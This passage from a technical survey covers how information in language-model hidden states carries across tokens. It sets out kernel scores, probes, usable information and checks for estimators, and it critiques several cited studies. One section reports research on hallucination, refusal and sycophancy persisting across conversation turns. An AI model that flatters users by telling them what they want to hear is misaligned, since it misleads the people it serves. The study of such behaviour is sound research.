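The positive value is not evidence of dependence in such a small sample. If the y values were 0, 1, 1 instead of 1, 0, 1, HSIC would be higher, at 0.093. Sample HSIC values are almost always positive, so a test needs a threshold. The test in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* uses a threshold that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and other tests compare the value with HSIC values from shuffled pairs.

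### Centred kernel alignment and matrix-based entropy

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) divides HSIC by the value it takes when each variable is compared with itself:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √[HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y)].

The score lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the two sets of states have the same centred similarities, up to a constant factor.

Matrix-based entropy uses the same tables without centring them. Dividing K by n makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, as probabilities do, and the score is the entropy of those eigenvalues. If all n states are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If they are all very far apart, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the entropy is log n. Multiplying K and L entry by entry gives a table for the pair, and the substitute for mutual information is

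I = H(K) + H(L) − H(K ∘ L),

with each table divided by n first.

Here are all three scores for the three points above:

| Bandwidth σ | HSIC | CKA | Matrix-based score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.00000008 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |

If the three points are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.92 bits in every row. The matrix-based score matches it only when the bandwidth is so small that the kernel treats every distinct value as completely different. With hidden states, that setting gives the same trivial answer at every lag. A larger bandwidth hides fine differences between states, much as noise or wide bins do, so the choice of bandwidth partly determines what the score measures.

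Multiplying every state by 10 has the same effect as dividing the bandwidth by 10. Rotating the states has no effect because it preserves distances. According to *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method*, a greater HSIC means greater dependence, but HSIC values can safely be compared this way only when the kernel, the sample size and the spread of the states are the same.

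Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, used the matrix-based score to compare each layer's state with the embedding of the correct next token. They scaled all vectors to length 1, set σ to 1 and used 50 to 100 test examples. In one experiment, with GPT-2 Small trained to continue number sequences, the score rose to 0.33 in layers 10 and 11 and fell to 0.15 in layer 12, the last. They concluded that the upper-middle layers hold the most generalisable information and that the final layers shift toward memorisation.

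These scores cannot be amounts of information in bits. On sequences of the kind used in training, the answer was one of 13 equally likely numbers, and the model's answers from layer 12 were 100% correct, which requires log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits of information about the answer. The score also more than halved between layers 11 and 12, while overall accuracy fell only from 71.7% to 70.5%. The peak may still reflect a real change in how the states are arranged, since other kernels gave the same overall shape.

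### Angles between successive states

The cosine similarity of two states is the cosine of the angle between them. Unlike HSIC, it compares the earlier state directly with the later one, so it can be computed from a single text. It therefore measures resemblance instead of statistical dependence. If each state is (10, 1) or (10, −1), chosen by an independent coin toss, successive states share no information, but their cosine similarity is always at least 0.98. If each later state is instead the earlier one rotated by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity is 0, although either state determines the other.

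Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, used angles to study whether a model's behaviour in one answer carries over to the next. Their framework, History Echoes, covers hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They ran three open models through 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns for each of six datasets and compared two measures:

- **Persistence of behaviour.** They added the probability that the behaviour recurs after an answer that shows it to the probability that it stays absent after an answer that does not. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. It averaged 1.31, from about 1.12 for hallucination to 1.59 for refusal.
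- **Separation of states.** They averaged the hidden states at the first token of answers with the behaviour, did the same for answers without it, and measured the angle between the two averages. It was 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination and 34 to 67 degrees for refusal.

The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.78 across models and datasets. When a model switched behaviour, its state rotated on average by only 77% of the angle between the averages. Simhi and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a trace of the previous answer and describe the model as geometrically trapped.

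The angle between two averages does not depend on the order of the answers, so it cannot measure what carries over from one answer to the next. Shuffling the topics left the angles about the same but removed most of the persistence. The angle is better understood as a measure of how distinctly the model represents a behaviour.

Much of the persistence may also come from the order of the questions. Each conversation placed similar questions next to each other, and these can trigger the same behaviour without any influence from the previous answer. In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, Simhi and colleagues kept the question the same and varied the behaviour in the previous answer. The sums were only 1.03 to 1.20. For the two refusal datasets they were 1.17 and 1.05, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 across the three models in the main experiment.

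The table summarises what the four scores can support:

| Score | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC | A test of dependence; a ranking under fixed settings | An amount in bits; comparison across models or bandwidths |
| CKA | A ranking of how similarly two sets of states arrange the same texts | An amount in bits; comparison across bandwidths or sample sizes |
| Matrix-based score | A ranking of layers or steps under fixed settings | An amount in bits, except in special cases; comparison across bandwidths |
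| Cosine similarity | How closely two states in the same space point in one direction | Any conclusion about dependence |

### Information peaks during reasoning

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, used HSIC to look for moments when a reasoning model's state becomes unusually informative about the correct answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study covered QwQ-32B and five models that DeepSeek had trained from Qwen and Llama models.

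The researchers ran each model on 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset and recorded the last-layer state at about 510 generated tokens per problem, treating each token as a step. They also ran the model on the correct answer by itself (the whole worked solution, not just the final number) and recorded that state. They then computed HSIC between each step's state and the answer's state and called the result mutual information.

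A step counted as a peak if its value exceeded Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the steps fall below. Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. The researchers compared five of the reasoning models with related models that had no special reasoning training:

| Original model | Mean HSIC, original | Mean HSIC, reasoning | Peak size, original | Peak size, reasoning |
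|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.31 | 3.35 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.77 | 4.04 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Peak size is the average distance of the peaks from the median, in units of the interquartile range (Q₃ − Q₁). Both measures were higher in every reasoning model. Two of the models also had larger peaks than their originals on science and medical questions.

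Next, the researchers converted the states at the peaks into the tokens the model was most likely to produce. Many were words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which they called thinking tokens. Three experiments tested whether these words matter:

- **Suppression.** Setting the probability of thinking tokens to zero reduced accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, while suppressing the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. The decline was uneven, partly because a model that could not write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead.
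- **Recycling.** When the model produced a thinking token, the researchers passed the hidden state through one middle or upper layer a second time. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, by 20% relative to its original score.
- **Continuation.** Adding a thinking token to the end of an answer made the model continue reasoning. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, accuracy kept improving beyond 1,024 tokens, where the ordinary model had levelled off.

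### Do the peaks measure information about the answer?

Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems about the probability of error, p. One is an application of Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error for a given amount of information. The other sets a maximum:

p ≤ ½ [ H(y) − Σ I(y; h_j | h_1, …, h_(j−1)) ].

Here y is the correct answer and h_j is the state at step j. By the chain rule, the sum equals the information that the states together hold about the answer. The experiment instead measured each step separately, so a peak at step 200 might repeat information already present at step 100 and add nothing to the sum.

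The exact mutual information would have no peaks, because by the injectivity theorem every state identifies its problem and so determines the worked solution. The second theorem would then set the maximum error at zero, yet these models make mistakes. The proof assumes that the model always chooses the most probable answer given its states, which requires a perfect decoder, so the theorem does not limit the errors of a real model.

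The reported values also don't fit the formula in the paper's appendix, which is the HSIC formula above with a Gaussian kernel. Since that kernel lies between 0 and 1, the formula cannot give more than

¼ × n² / (n − 1)²,

which is 1 for two samples and 0.26 for 100. The mean values for all three Qwen pairs are above 1. The calculation must therefore include some scaling that the appendix does not describe. It also gives a range of 50 to 400 for the bandwidth search but not the criterion for choosing a value. This makes the 70-fold difference between the reasoning models' means, from 0.06 to 4.04, impossible to interpret.

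It is also unclear what served as the sample. HSIC needs many pairs, but a single problem provides only one state per step and one answer state. Using the 100 problems as the sample would give a single curve, but the paper shows one for each problem. The pairs may have been the matching coordinates of the two state vectors. HSIC would then measure how well one vector's coordinates predict the other's, which is closer to cosine similarity than to information shared across problems.

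The rarity of the peaks is also weak evidence, because the peak rule flags some values even in random noise. It would mark about 0.35% of values from a bell curve as high peaks, and 4.8% of values from an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. The observed rates ranged from 0.5% to 4.8%.

The suppression and recycling experiments are more direct evidence, but they test the words rather than the HSIC values. Words such as "So" and "Let" are common in mathematical reasoning, so banning them could disrupt a model more than banning random tokens it would rarely use. The paper does not mention matching the two groups by frequency. The correct answer is unavailable during a test, so recycling was triggered by a list of words recorded beforehand. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a model that had solved 15 would improve by 20% if it solved three more.

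### A follow-up with calibrated bandwidths

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, repeated the peak analysis on three of the DeepSeek models, with 200 problems in each of four subjects. They used a bandwidth of 50 for the two Qwen models and set it separately for each problem for the Llama model, based on the median distance between states. They also tested several bandwidths on the smaller Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one peak:

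| Subject | σ = 10 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 | σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52 | 52 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 94 |
| Code | 89.5 | 91 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Logic | 41.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 60.5 |
| Common sense | 46.5 | 9.5 | 4 | 22 | 88 |

The bandwidth also affected which tokens had peaks. In mathematics and code, peaks fell mostly on punctuation and spaces at bandwidths of 25 or less, and on words such as "So" and "Let" at 100 or more. The link between peaks and thinking tokens therefore depends partly on the kernel's bandwidth. Yauw and colleagues warn against comparing peak rates across models with different bandwidths.

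Peak tokens often differed between answers to the same problem. The researchers generated three answers to each mathematics problem and divided the number of peak tokens common to all three by the number found in any of them. Among problems with peaks, this ratio averaged 0.23 and 0.28 for the Qwen models and 0.09 for the Llama model. The ratio also did not reliably distinguish problems that a model always solved from the others.

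Yauw and colleagues report that "genuine" solutions have fewer peaks than "lucky" ones, but their own numbers contradict this. They counted a problem as genuine only if all three answers were correct and shared at least one peak token, so every genuine problem had peaks. For the larger Qwen model, 106 of the 200 mathematics problems had no peaks in any of the three answers. At most 12 of these could be problems the model never solved, so at least 94 of the 120 lucky problems had no peaks. The genuine group should therefore have more peaks because of how the researchers defined it.

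In all three models, peak tokens overlapped with those that a separate measure identified as needing deeper processing. The prediction settled only in the upper layers for 63% to 94% of peak tokens, compared with 46% to 76% of all tokens. Peaks of some kind also appeared in most combinations of model and subject. But the follow-up reused Qian and colleagues' HSIC implementation, so it does not resolve the questions about scaling and sampling.

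### Adapting the scores to pairs of states

These studies compare states with an answer. To study memory, a researcher can replace the answer with an earlier state and use texts as the sample:

1. Run the model on n texts. From each, take an earlier state such as h(100, 20) and a later one such as h(150, 30).
2. Set the bandwidth for each layer by one rule, such as the median distance between its states, and use the same rule at every lag.
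3. Compute HSIC or CKA at each lag with the same texts.
4. Repeat with half and double the bandwidth, and rely only on rankings that stay the same.

Chang and colleagues used a similar design for news summaries. At each of 50 generation steps, they compared the model's states across documents with the corresponding reference summaries. The score rose as the model wrote more. Replacing the reference summaries with states from an earlier step would measure similarity across a time lag.

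A test of independence is of little use here, because two states from the same text nearly always depend on each other through the words they share. Ranking lags by similarity score is more useful, but high dimensions can distort the ranking. Random vectors of 2,880 numbers are all about equally far apart, so with 100 texts their centred similarity tables are nearly identical, and CKA is near 1 even for unrelated states. CKA scores therefore need a baseline from shuffled pairs, computed separately at each lag.

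## Decoding earlier computation from later states with probes

Researchers use probes to test which results of an earlier computation a later state still contains. Similarity scores can rank lags but cannot show this. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen target from hidden states while the language model's weights stay fixed. If a probe can use the state at token 150 to predict something the model worked out at token 100, the later state contains at least that much information about the earlier computation.

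### Training a probe across a lag

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much of h(100, 20) a decoder can recover from h(100 + k, 30) at several lags k.

1. Choose a feature of the earlier computation with a known set of values. It could be the token at position 100, a property such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural, or a code that records which of 64 clusters h(100, 20) falls into. A randomly assigned value, such as a passcode, is the cleanest target because no other words hint at it.
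2. Run the model on many texts and record the feature and the later state at each lag.
3. Divide the texts into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the states from one text in the same set. If the feature depends heavily on the word, as part of speech does, keep some words out of the training set too. Otherwise the probe can succeed by memorising a word list.
4. Train a separate probe at each lag, with the same design and the same number of texts. It should give a probability for every possible value.
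5. On the test texts, average log₂ (1/p), where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct value. This is the held-out loss in bits. Subtract it from the loss of a baseline that ignores the state and always gives the overall frequencies.

With 64 equally common codes, the baseline's loss is 6 bits. If a probe's loss is 3.5 bits at a lag of 8 tokens, it has recovered 2.5 bits, and if its loss is 5.2 bits at a lag of 128 tokens, it has recovered 0.8 bits.

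If each state identifies its text, the exact information is the same at both lags. The fall from 2.5 to 0.8 bits means the feature has become harder for this kind of probe to read.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this difference in loss a general definition. They call it predictive V-information, where V is the family of predictors that the decoder may use, such as all linear classifiers. For a state X and a target Y,

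H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ log₂ (1 / f[x](y)) ],

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to y given input x, and ∅ means no input. The family V must include predictors that ignore the state, so the result is never negative. It is zero when X and Y are independent, and it equals mutual information when V contains every possible predictor.

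Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on which variable is being predicted from which. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no known efficient method on an ordinary computer recovers them from the product. For a decoder with limited computing power, the primes therefore give far more usable information about the product than the product gives about the primes. Similarly, a probe may predict a later state well from an early one but recover little about the early state from the later one.

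Processing can also increase usable information, though the data-processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information. The standard example is decryption, which lets a text classifier identify a message's topic without adding any mutual information. A rise in usable information from one layer to the next therefore means that the model has made the information more accessible.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows how much the decoder matters in a real model. Early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could decode whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from the hidden states before the difference appeared in the model's output. In the smaller Pythia-1B, replacing the output layer from training step 256 with the one from step 1,000, without changing the hidden states, reduced the next-token loss by 1.50 nats, or 2.2 bits.

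Usable information is a lower bound on mutual information if the best predictor without input matches the target's true distribution. For a discrete label, a baseline that predicts the label's frequencies meets this condition. H_V(Y | ∅) then equals H(Y), while H_V(Y | X) is at least H(Y | X).

It is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√N for N samples if the family of predictors is limited enough. For linear predictors with small weights, and states and targets scaled to a length of at most 1, their bound keeps the error below 0.32 nats at least 90% of the time with 10,000 samples. This bound is loose, but it does not depend on the number of dimensions or on the mutual information.

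*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which compares the probabilities of the correct value with and without the state for a single text. If the baseline gives the correct code a probability of 1/64 and the probe gives it 1/4, the text contributes 4 bits. If the probe gives it only 1/128, the text contributes −1 bit. Plotting these values shows whether the states preserve a little of the feature for most texts or nearly all of it for a few, which can't be seen from the average.

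### From accuracy to bits

Many papers report only a probe's accuracy. Fano's inequality converts accuracy into a lower bound on mutual information. For K equally likely labels and an error rate of ε,

I(label; state) ≥ log₂ K − h(ε) − ε log₂ (K − 1),

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Someone who knows only the probe's guess may lack two things. One is whether the guess is wrong, which is worth at most h(ε) bits. The other is the correct label when the guess is wrong, which is worth at most log₂ (K − 1) bits and matters only a fraction ε of the time. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) gives the sum of these two terms as the greatest uncertainty possible at that error rate. The probe computes its guess from the state, so the state must contain at least as much information as the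 guess.

With 16 labels and 70% accuracy, the bound is 4 − 0.88 − 1.17 = 1.95 bits. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a simpler version that replaces h(ε) with its maximum of 1 bit. The bound is then (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1, or 1.8 bits in this example.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) show in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that the bound is exact only if every guess is equally likely to be wrong and all the wrong labels are equally likely. Otherwise it can be far too low. Suppose there are four labels and the state reveals only which pair the label belongs to. The state holds 1 bit, but the best probe is right half the time, so the bound is 0.21 bits. The held-out loss would give 1 bit, so it is the better measure when a study reports both.

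If some labels are more common than others, the label's entropy replaces log₂ K. A label that is "no" in 90% of texts has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A probe with 90% accuracy guarantees 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 bits, because always answering "no" would be just as accurate.

### Memorisation and control tasks

A powerful probe might learn a task from its training labels, so its accuracy might depend little on how the state represents the feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that identified parts of speech from the states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every context, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy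 on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra capacity added almost nothing on the real task but made memorising much easier. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with 97.2% accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular method of limiting a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity.

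*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the state encodes the feature. But in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probe scored 74.48% on a control task that assigns each word a random tag. This score made the probe look unselective, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. Because a given word always gets the same tag, a state that identifies the word also determines the tag. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can read the word from the state.

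When researchers pool states from many positions, a probe can also exploit the position itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with this problem in probes that predict whether patching will work, meaning whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising early states. The study used two controls:

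- **Origin control.** All states at one position get the same random label, which a probe can learn only by working out where a state came from.
- **Within-position control.** The real labels are shuffled among states at the same position, so position remains as useful as before but the details of each state become useless.

The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. All 50 probes beat the within-position control, by an average of 0.28 on the Llama model and 0.26 on the Qwen model. A study of memory can build a similar control by shuffling the earlier feature among texts, separately for each position and lag.

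### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels as well as how accurate the probe becomes. They imagine a sender who has the states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The question is how many bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label. Their online code works as follows:

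1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, at log₂ (1/p) bits per label.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with larger blocks until no labels remain.

A probe that learns a simple rule from a few examples gives a short code. One that has to memorise makes expensive mistakes for longer. Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo comparison with a probe that has two hidden layers:

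| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task (%) | Accuracy, control task (%) | Code length, real task (kbits) | Code length, control task (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags still took almost twice as many bits. In layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points, while the code lengths differed by a factor of five. Code length was also stable across ten probe designs, unlike accuracy. A second code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, led to the same conclusions.

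Code length also gives a conservative estimate of the mutual information in bits. Sending n labels without the states takes about n × H(label) bits, and using the states saves at most n times the mutual information on average. Memorising cannot inflate this saving, because the probe predicts each label before training on it. The probe's early mistakes reduce the saving, but they matter less as the dataset grows, so comparisons between lags need the same number of texts.

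### Dependence on the target

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object that a probe's loss can depend more on how variable the target is than on how much information the target shares with the state. Suppose X takes the values 1 to 10 with equal probability, Y₁ is always 0, and Y₂ equals X half of the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts Y₁ perfectly and often gets Y₂ wrong, although X shares no information with Y₁ and 1.66 bits with Y₂.

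Subtracting the probe's loss from the baseline's solves this problem. For Y₁, both losses are zero. For Y₂, the baseline's loss is 2.66 bits and the best probe's is 1 bit, so the difference is the correct 1.66 bits. Using the same earlier feature as the target at every lag also helps, because the baseline then stays the same.

For real-valued targets, Xu and colleagues proved that when the predictors are Gaussians with a linear mean and a fixed variance of ½, V-information equals R² times the variance of the target. R² is the share of that variance that linear regression explains. Let X and ε be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let Y = a(X + ε). The variance of Y is 2a² and R² is ½, so V-information is a² nats. Setting a to 10 gives 100 nats, although the mutual information between X and Y is 0.5 bits for any nonzero a.

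This error occurs because predictors with a fixed variance cannot adjust to the target's spread. If they fit the variance instead, the formula becomes ½ log₂ [1 / (1 − R²)], which gives 0.5 bits at every scale when R² = 0.5. The error matters for probes that predict whole hidden states, since these vectors often have larger norms in deeper layers. It does not affect probes that predict labels or codes.

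Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained probes on a model with about 0.3 billion parameters that had learned an artificial grammar. Given all the prefix states, the probes predicted the next token well but were not clearly better than chance for later tokens. Probes that predicted future hidden states had similar errors at every distance. The researchers concluded that probing did not clearly show how far ahead the model plans. This conclusion may undervalue the token probes, because the researchers' own measure also fell rapidly with distance on this grammar, so near-chance results for later tokens may have been correct. Predicting hidden states was much harder, since each distance had a new target of 1,024 numbers.

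### Recovering a value from hundreds of tokens earlier

Karim and colleagues used the kind of randomly assigned target that suits a study of memory. Their prompts set a variable, such as KEY1 = [apple], followed it with filler text and a competing variable, and then asked for the value of KEY1. There were about 50 possible values. In trials where Qwen2.5-3B answered with the wrong value, they trained linear probes to find the correct one from the state at the answer position:

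| Distance (tokens) | Embedding | Layer 18 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| 512 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |

Chance accuracy is about 2%. Fano's inequality converts the layer-35 results into about 3.3 and 1.3 bits, out of a possible 5.6. Karim and colleagues treat this kind of conversion as approximate, because selecting only the wrong answers may make some values more common than others. The model's errors show that a value can be decodable without determining the output.

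The low accuracy at layer 18 suggests that the value became readable at the answer position only in the upper layers. Attention may have copied it there from the original assignment, which was still in the visible text. Karim and colleagues explain the decline over distance with a theorem about chains of noisy steps. If each step keeps at most a fraction α of the information, k steps keep at most α^k. But the theorem requires each step to depend on the past only through the step before it, and attention can read a distant position directly, so the theorem gives no reason to expect this kind of decay in a transformer.

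A probe could also receive the visible text along with the state. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes usable conditional information, which measures how much a state helps a decoder that already has another variable. If that variable is the text, a positive result may only mean that the state saves the decoder some computation, such as finding the right assignment among the filler.

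### Future tokens and belief states

In *Future Lens*, an early study, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) decoded in the other direction, predicting later tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B. Besides using linear probes, they copied the state into a separate run of the model, after a short prompt of trained vectors, and let the model continue from there, so the decoder included the model's own upper layers. This method was the most accurate, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where it matched more than 48% of the model's later predictions. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens reached 20.1% for the token after next.

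The 48% overstates what the single state contributed. The separate run also received the tokens the model had generated in between, so when it predicted "York", for example, it had already seen "New". The test also included only places where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. For the token after next, accuracy rose from 26% when the model was least confident to 95% when it was most confident, so familiar phrases may account for much of the success.

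In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) decoded a summary of everything a transformer had seen so far. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move randomly between unseen states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can maintain a belief state, the probability of each unseen state given the tokens so far.

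One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next token could be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 in the second. A model that kept only its next-token prediction could not tell the two cases apart.

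For a process with three hidden states, linear regression recovered beliefs about those states from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final-layer state. The error was similar when the regression was fit on 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. With the beliefs shuffled among the inputs, the regression mapped every final-layer state to the same central point. But in this process the beliefs closely track the next-token probabilities, which the final layer has to produce anyway.

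Stronger evidence comes from a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The regression needed the states of all layers because the final layer alone did not represent the beliefs. But a transformer could recompute its beliefs from the visible tokens at each position, so decoding them does not show that one position passed them to the next.

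### Separating the predictable part from the new part

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, divide each hidden state into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. A standard sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each token's state separately, as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Their temporal version uses an attention layer to compute the predictable part from earlier states, subtracts it from the current state, and represents the remainder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

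They trained it on Gemma-2-2B's states for a billion tokens. On web text, the predictable part made up 80.5% of the state's length but explained only 17% of its variance, while the new part explained 66%. A long vector that explains little variance must be nearly the same in every state. Most of the predictable part may therefore be common to all texts, in which case it would reveal little about any particular earlier computation.

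A simpler test, in which the researchers approximated each state as closely as possible with a combination of up to 500 preceding states, gave a much higher figure of up to 80% of the variance explained. Chance accounts for only a small part of this, since 500 random directions would explain about 12% in a model with states of 4,096 numbers, such as Llama-3.1-8B. However, this test fits the combination to the current state, whereas a probe's weights must be fixed before it is applied to a test example. The attention layer in the temporal autoencoder also uses the current state to select from the past. Measuring how well the past alone predicts a state would require training a predictor that takes only earlier states as input and reporting its error on new texts.

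## Checking an estimate and separating dependence from causation

Every method described so far returns a number even when the two states are unrelated, the sample is too small or a bug has paired the wrong states. Six checks catch most of these errors. The checks that take the least work come first, so a researcher can reject a faulty estimator before putting more work into it.

| Check | Sound result | What a failure exposes |
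|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuffled pairs | Close to zero | Upward bias, or related texts in the sample |
| 2. Planted signals | Known amounts recovered, at least in the right order | Saturation, or compression that discards the signal |
| 3. Growing samples | Estimates settle | Too few texts |
| 4. Self-consistency | Basic laws of mutual information hold | Values that cannot be mutual information |
| 5. Untrained network | Differs from the trained one | Sharing that the architecture alone produces |
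| 6. Raw text | States share more than the passages do | Sharing that comes from the language |

### Shuffled pairs

The first check is to pair each earlier state with the later state from a different text, at the same position and lag, and then repeat the whole estimate, including any training. The true value for these shuffled pairs is zero. If several texts come from one book, the shuffle has to pair states from different books, or some real dependence will remain.

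The shuffled estimate is rarely exactly zero. For counted frequencies, it should be close to the plug-in bias, which limits how small a value a study can detect. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) puts this limit at about 0.00001 bits for 20 million sampled strings and leaves smaller values out of its fits. Repeating the shuffle shows how much the estimate varies by chance. If the states were unrelated, the unshuffled estimate would have a 1% chance of exceeding all of 99 shuffled ones.

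Subtracting the shuffled estimate from the real one can overcorrect, because the bias is usually smaller when the states are dependent. With 64 equally common codes and 10,000 texts, unrelated codes appear to share about 0.29 bits, because random pairings fill most of the 4,096 cells in the table of code pairs. If the later code is always a copy of the earlier one, only 64 cells ever fill, and the estimate is already within 0.01 bits of the true 6, so subtracting 0.29 would make it less accurate.

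### Planted signals

An estimator that returned zero for everything would pass the first check, so the second uses pairs that share a known amount. Foresti and colleagues found that no class of estimator was best everywhere, and good results on Gaussian data are therefore weak evidence about hidden states. In one family of tests they kept real images and controlled only how they paired them. The same approach works for states:

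1. Choose a property that every state determines, such as whether the text is in English or French, and use equal numbers of each.
2. Pair each earlier state with the later state of a random other text in the same language. The pair now shares exactly 1 bit.
3. For a weaker signal, take the later state from the other language 10% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits. For a stronger one, use 4 or 16 languages, which gives 2 or 4 bits.

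An estimator that returns 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 bits for true values of 0.53, 1 and 2 can still rank lags by how much information the states share, but not if it also returns the same value for 2 and 4 bits. The language a text is written in is easy to detect because it affects so much of the state. A subtler property, such as whether the first sentence has a plural subject, is a better test of any step that reduces the number of dimensions in the vectors.

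### Growing samples

The third check repeats the estimate with a quarter, a half and all of the texts. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) applies this check to the information that part-of-speech tags share across a sentence, and treats the estimates' convergence as evidence that the remaining bias is small. Estimates that keep falling as texts are added suggest sparse counts, while estimates that keep rising, as KSG's did in the four-dimensional benchmark test, suggest that the true value is higher.

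An estimate that stops changing as the researcher adds texts can still be wrong. For example, InfoNCE with a fixed number of candidates can't rise above its ceiling, however many texts the researcher adds. This is why the test with planted signals comes before this check.

### Self-consistency

Song and Ermon proposed three tests that need no known answer, because they rely on laws that mutual information always obeys:

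- **Independence.** Unrelated variables share nothing. Shuffled pairs already test this.
- **Data processing.** Replacing either state with a function of itself, such as half of its coordinates, must not raise the estimate. Adding such a function alongside the original state must leave the estimate unchanged.
- **Additivity.** Joining the states of two unrelated texts on each side must double the estimate.

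The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. One variable was an image and the other was its top rows, so the shared information had to grow with the number of rows. The data-processing test paired two copies of an image with two crops of it, one three rows shorter than the other. The smaller crop adds no new information, so the estimate should have been the same as for one image and the larger crop.

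| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed except at low values |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed except at low values |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on digits | Failed except at low values |
| Generative (variational autoencoders) | Failed | Failed on photographs | Passed |

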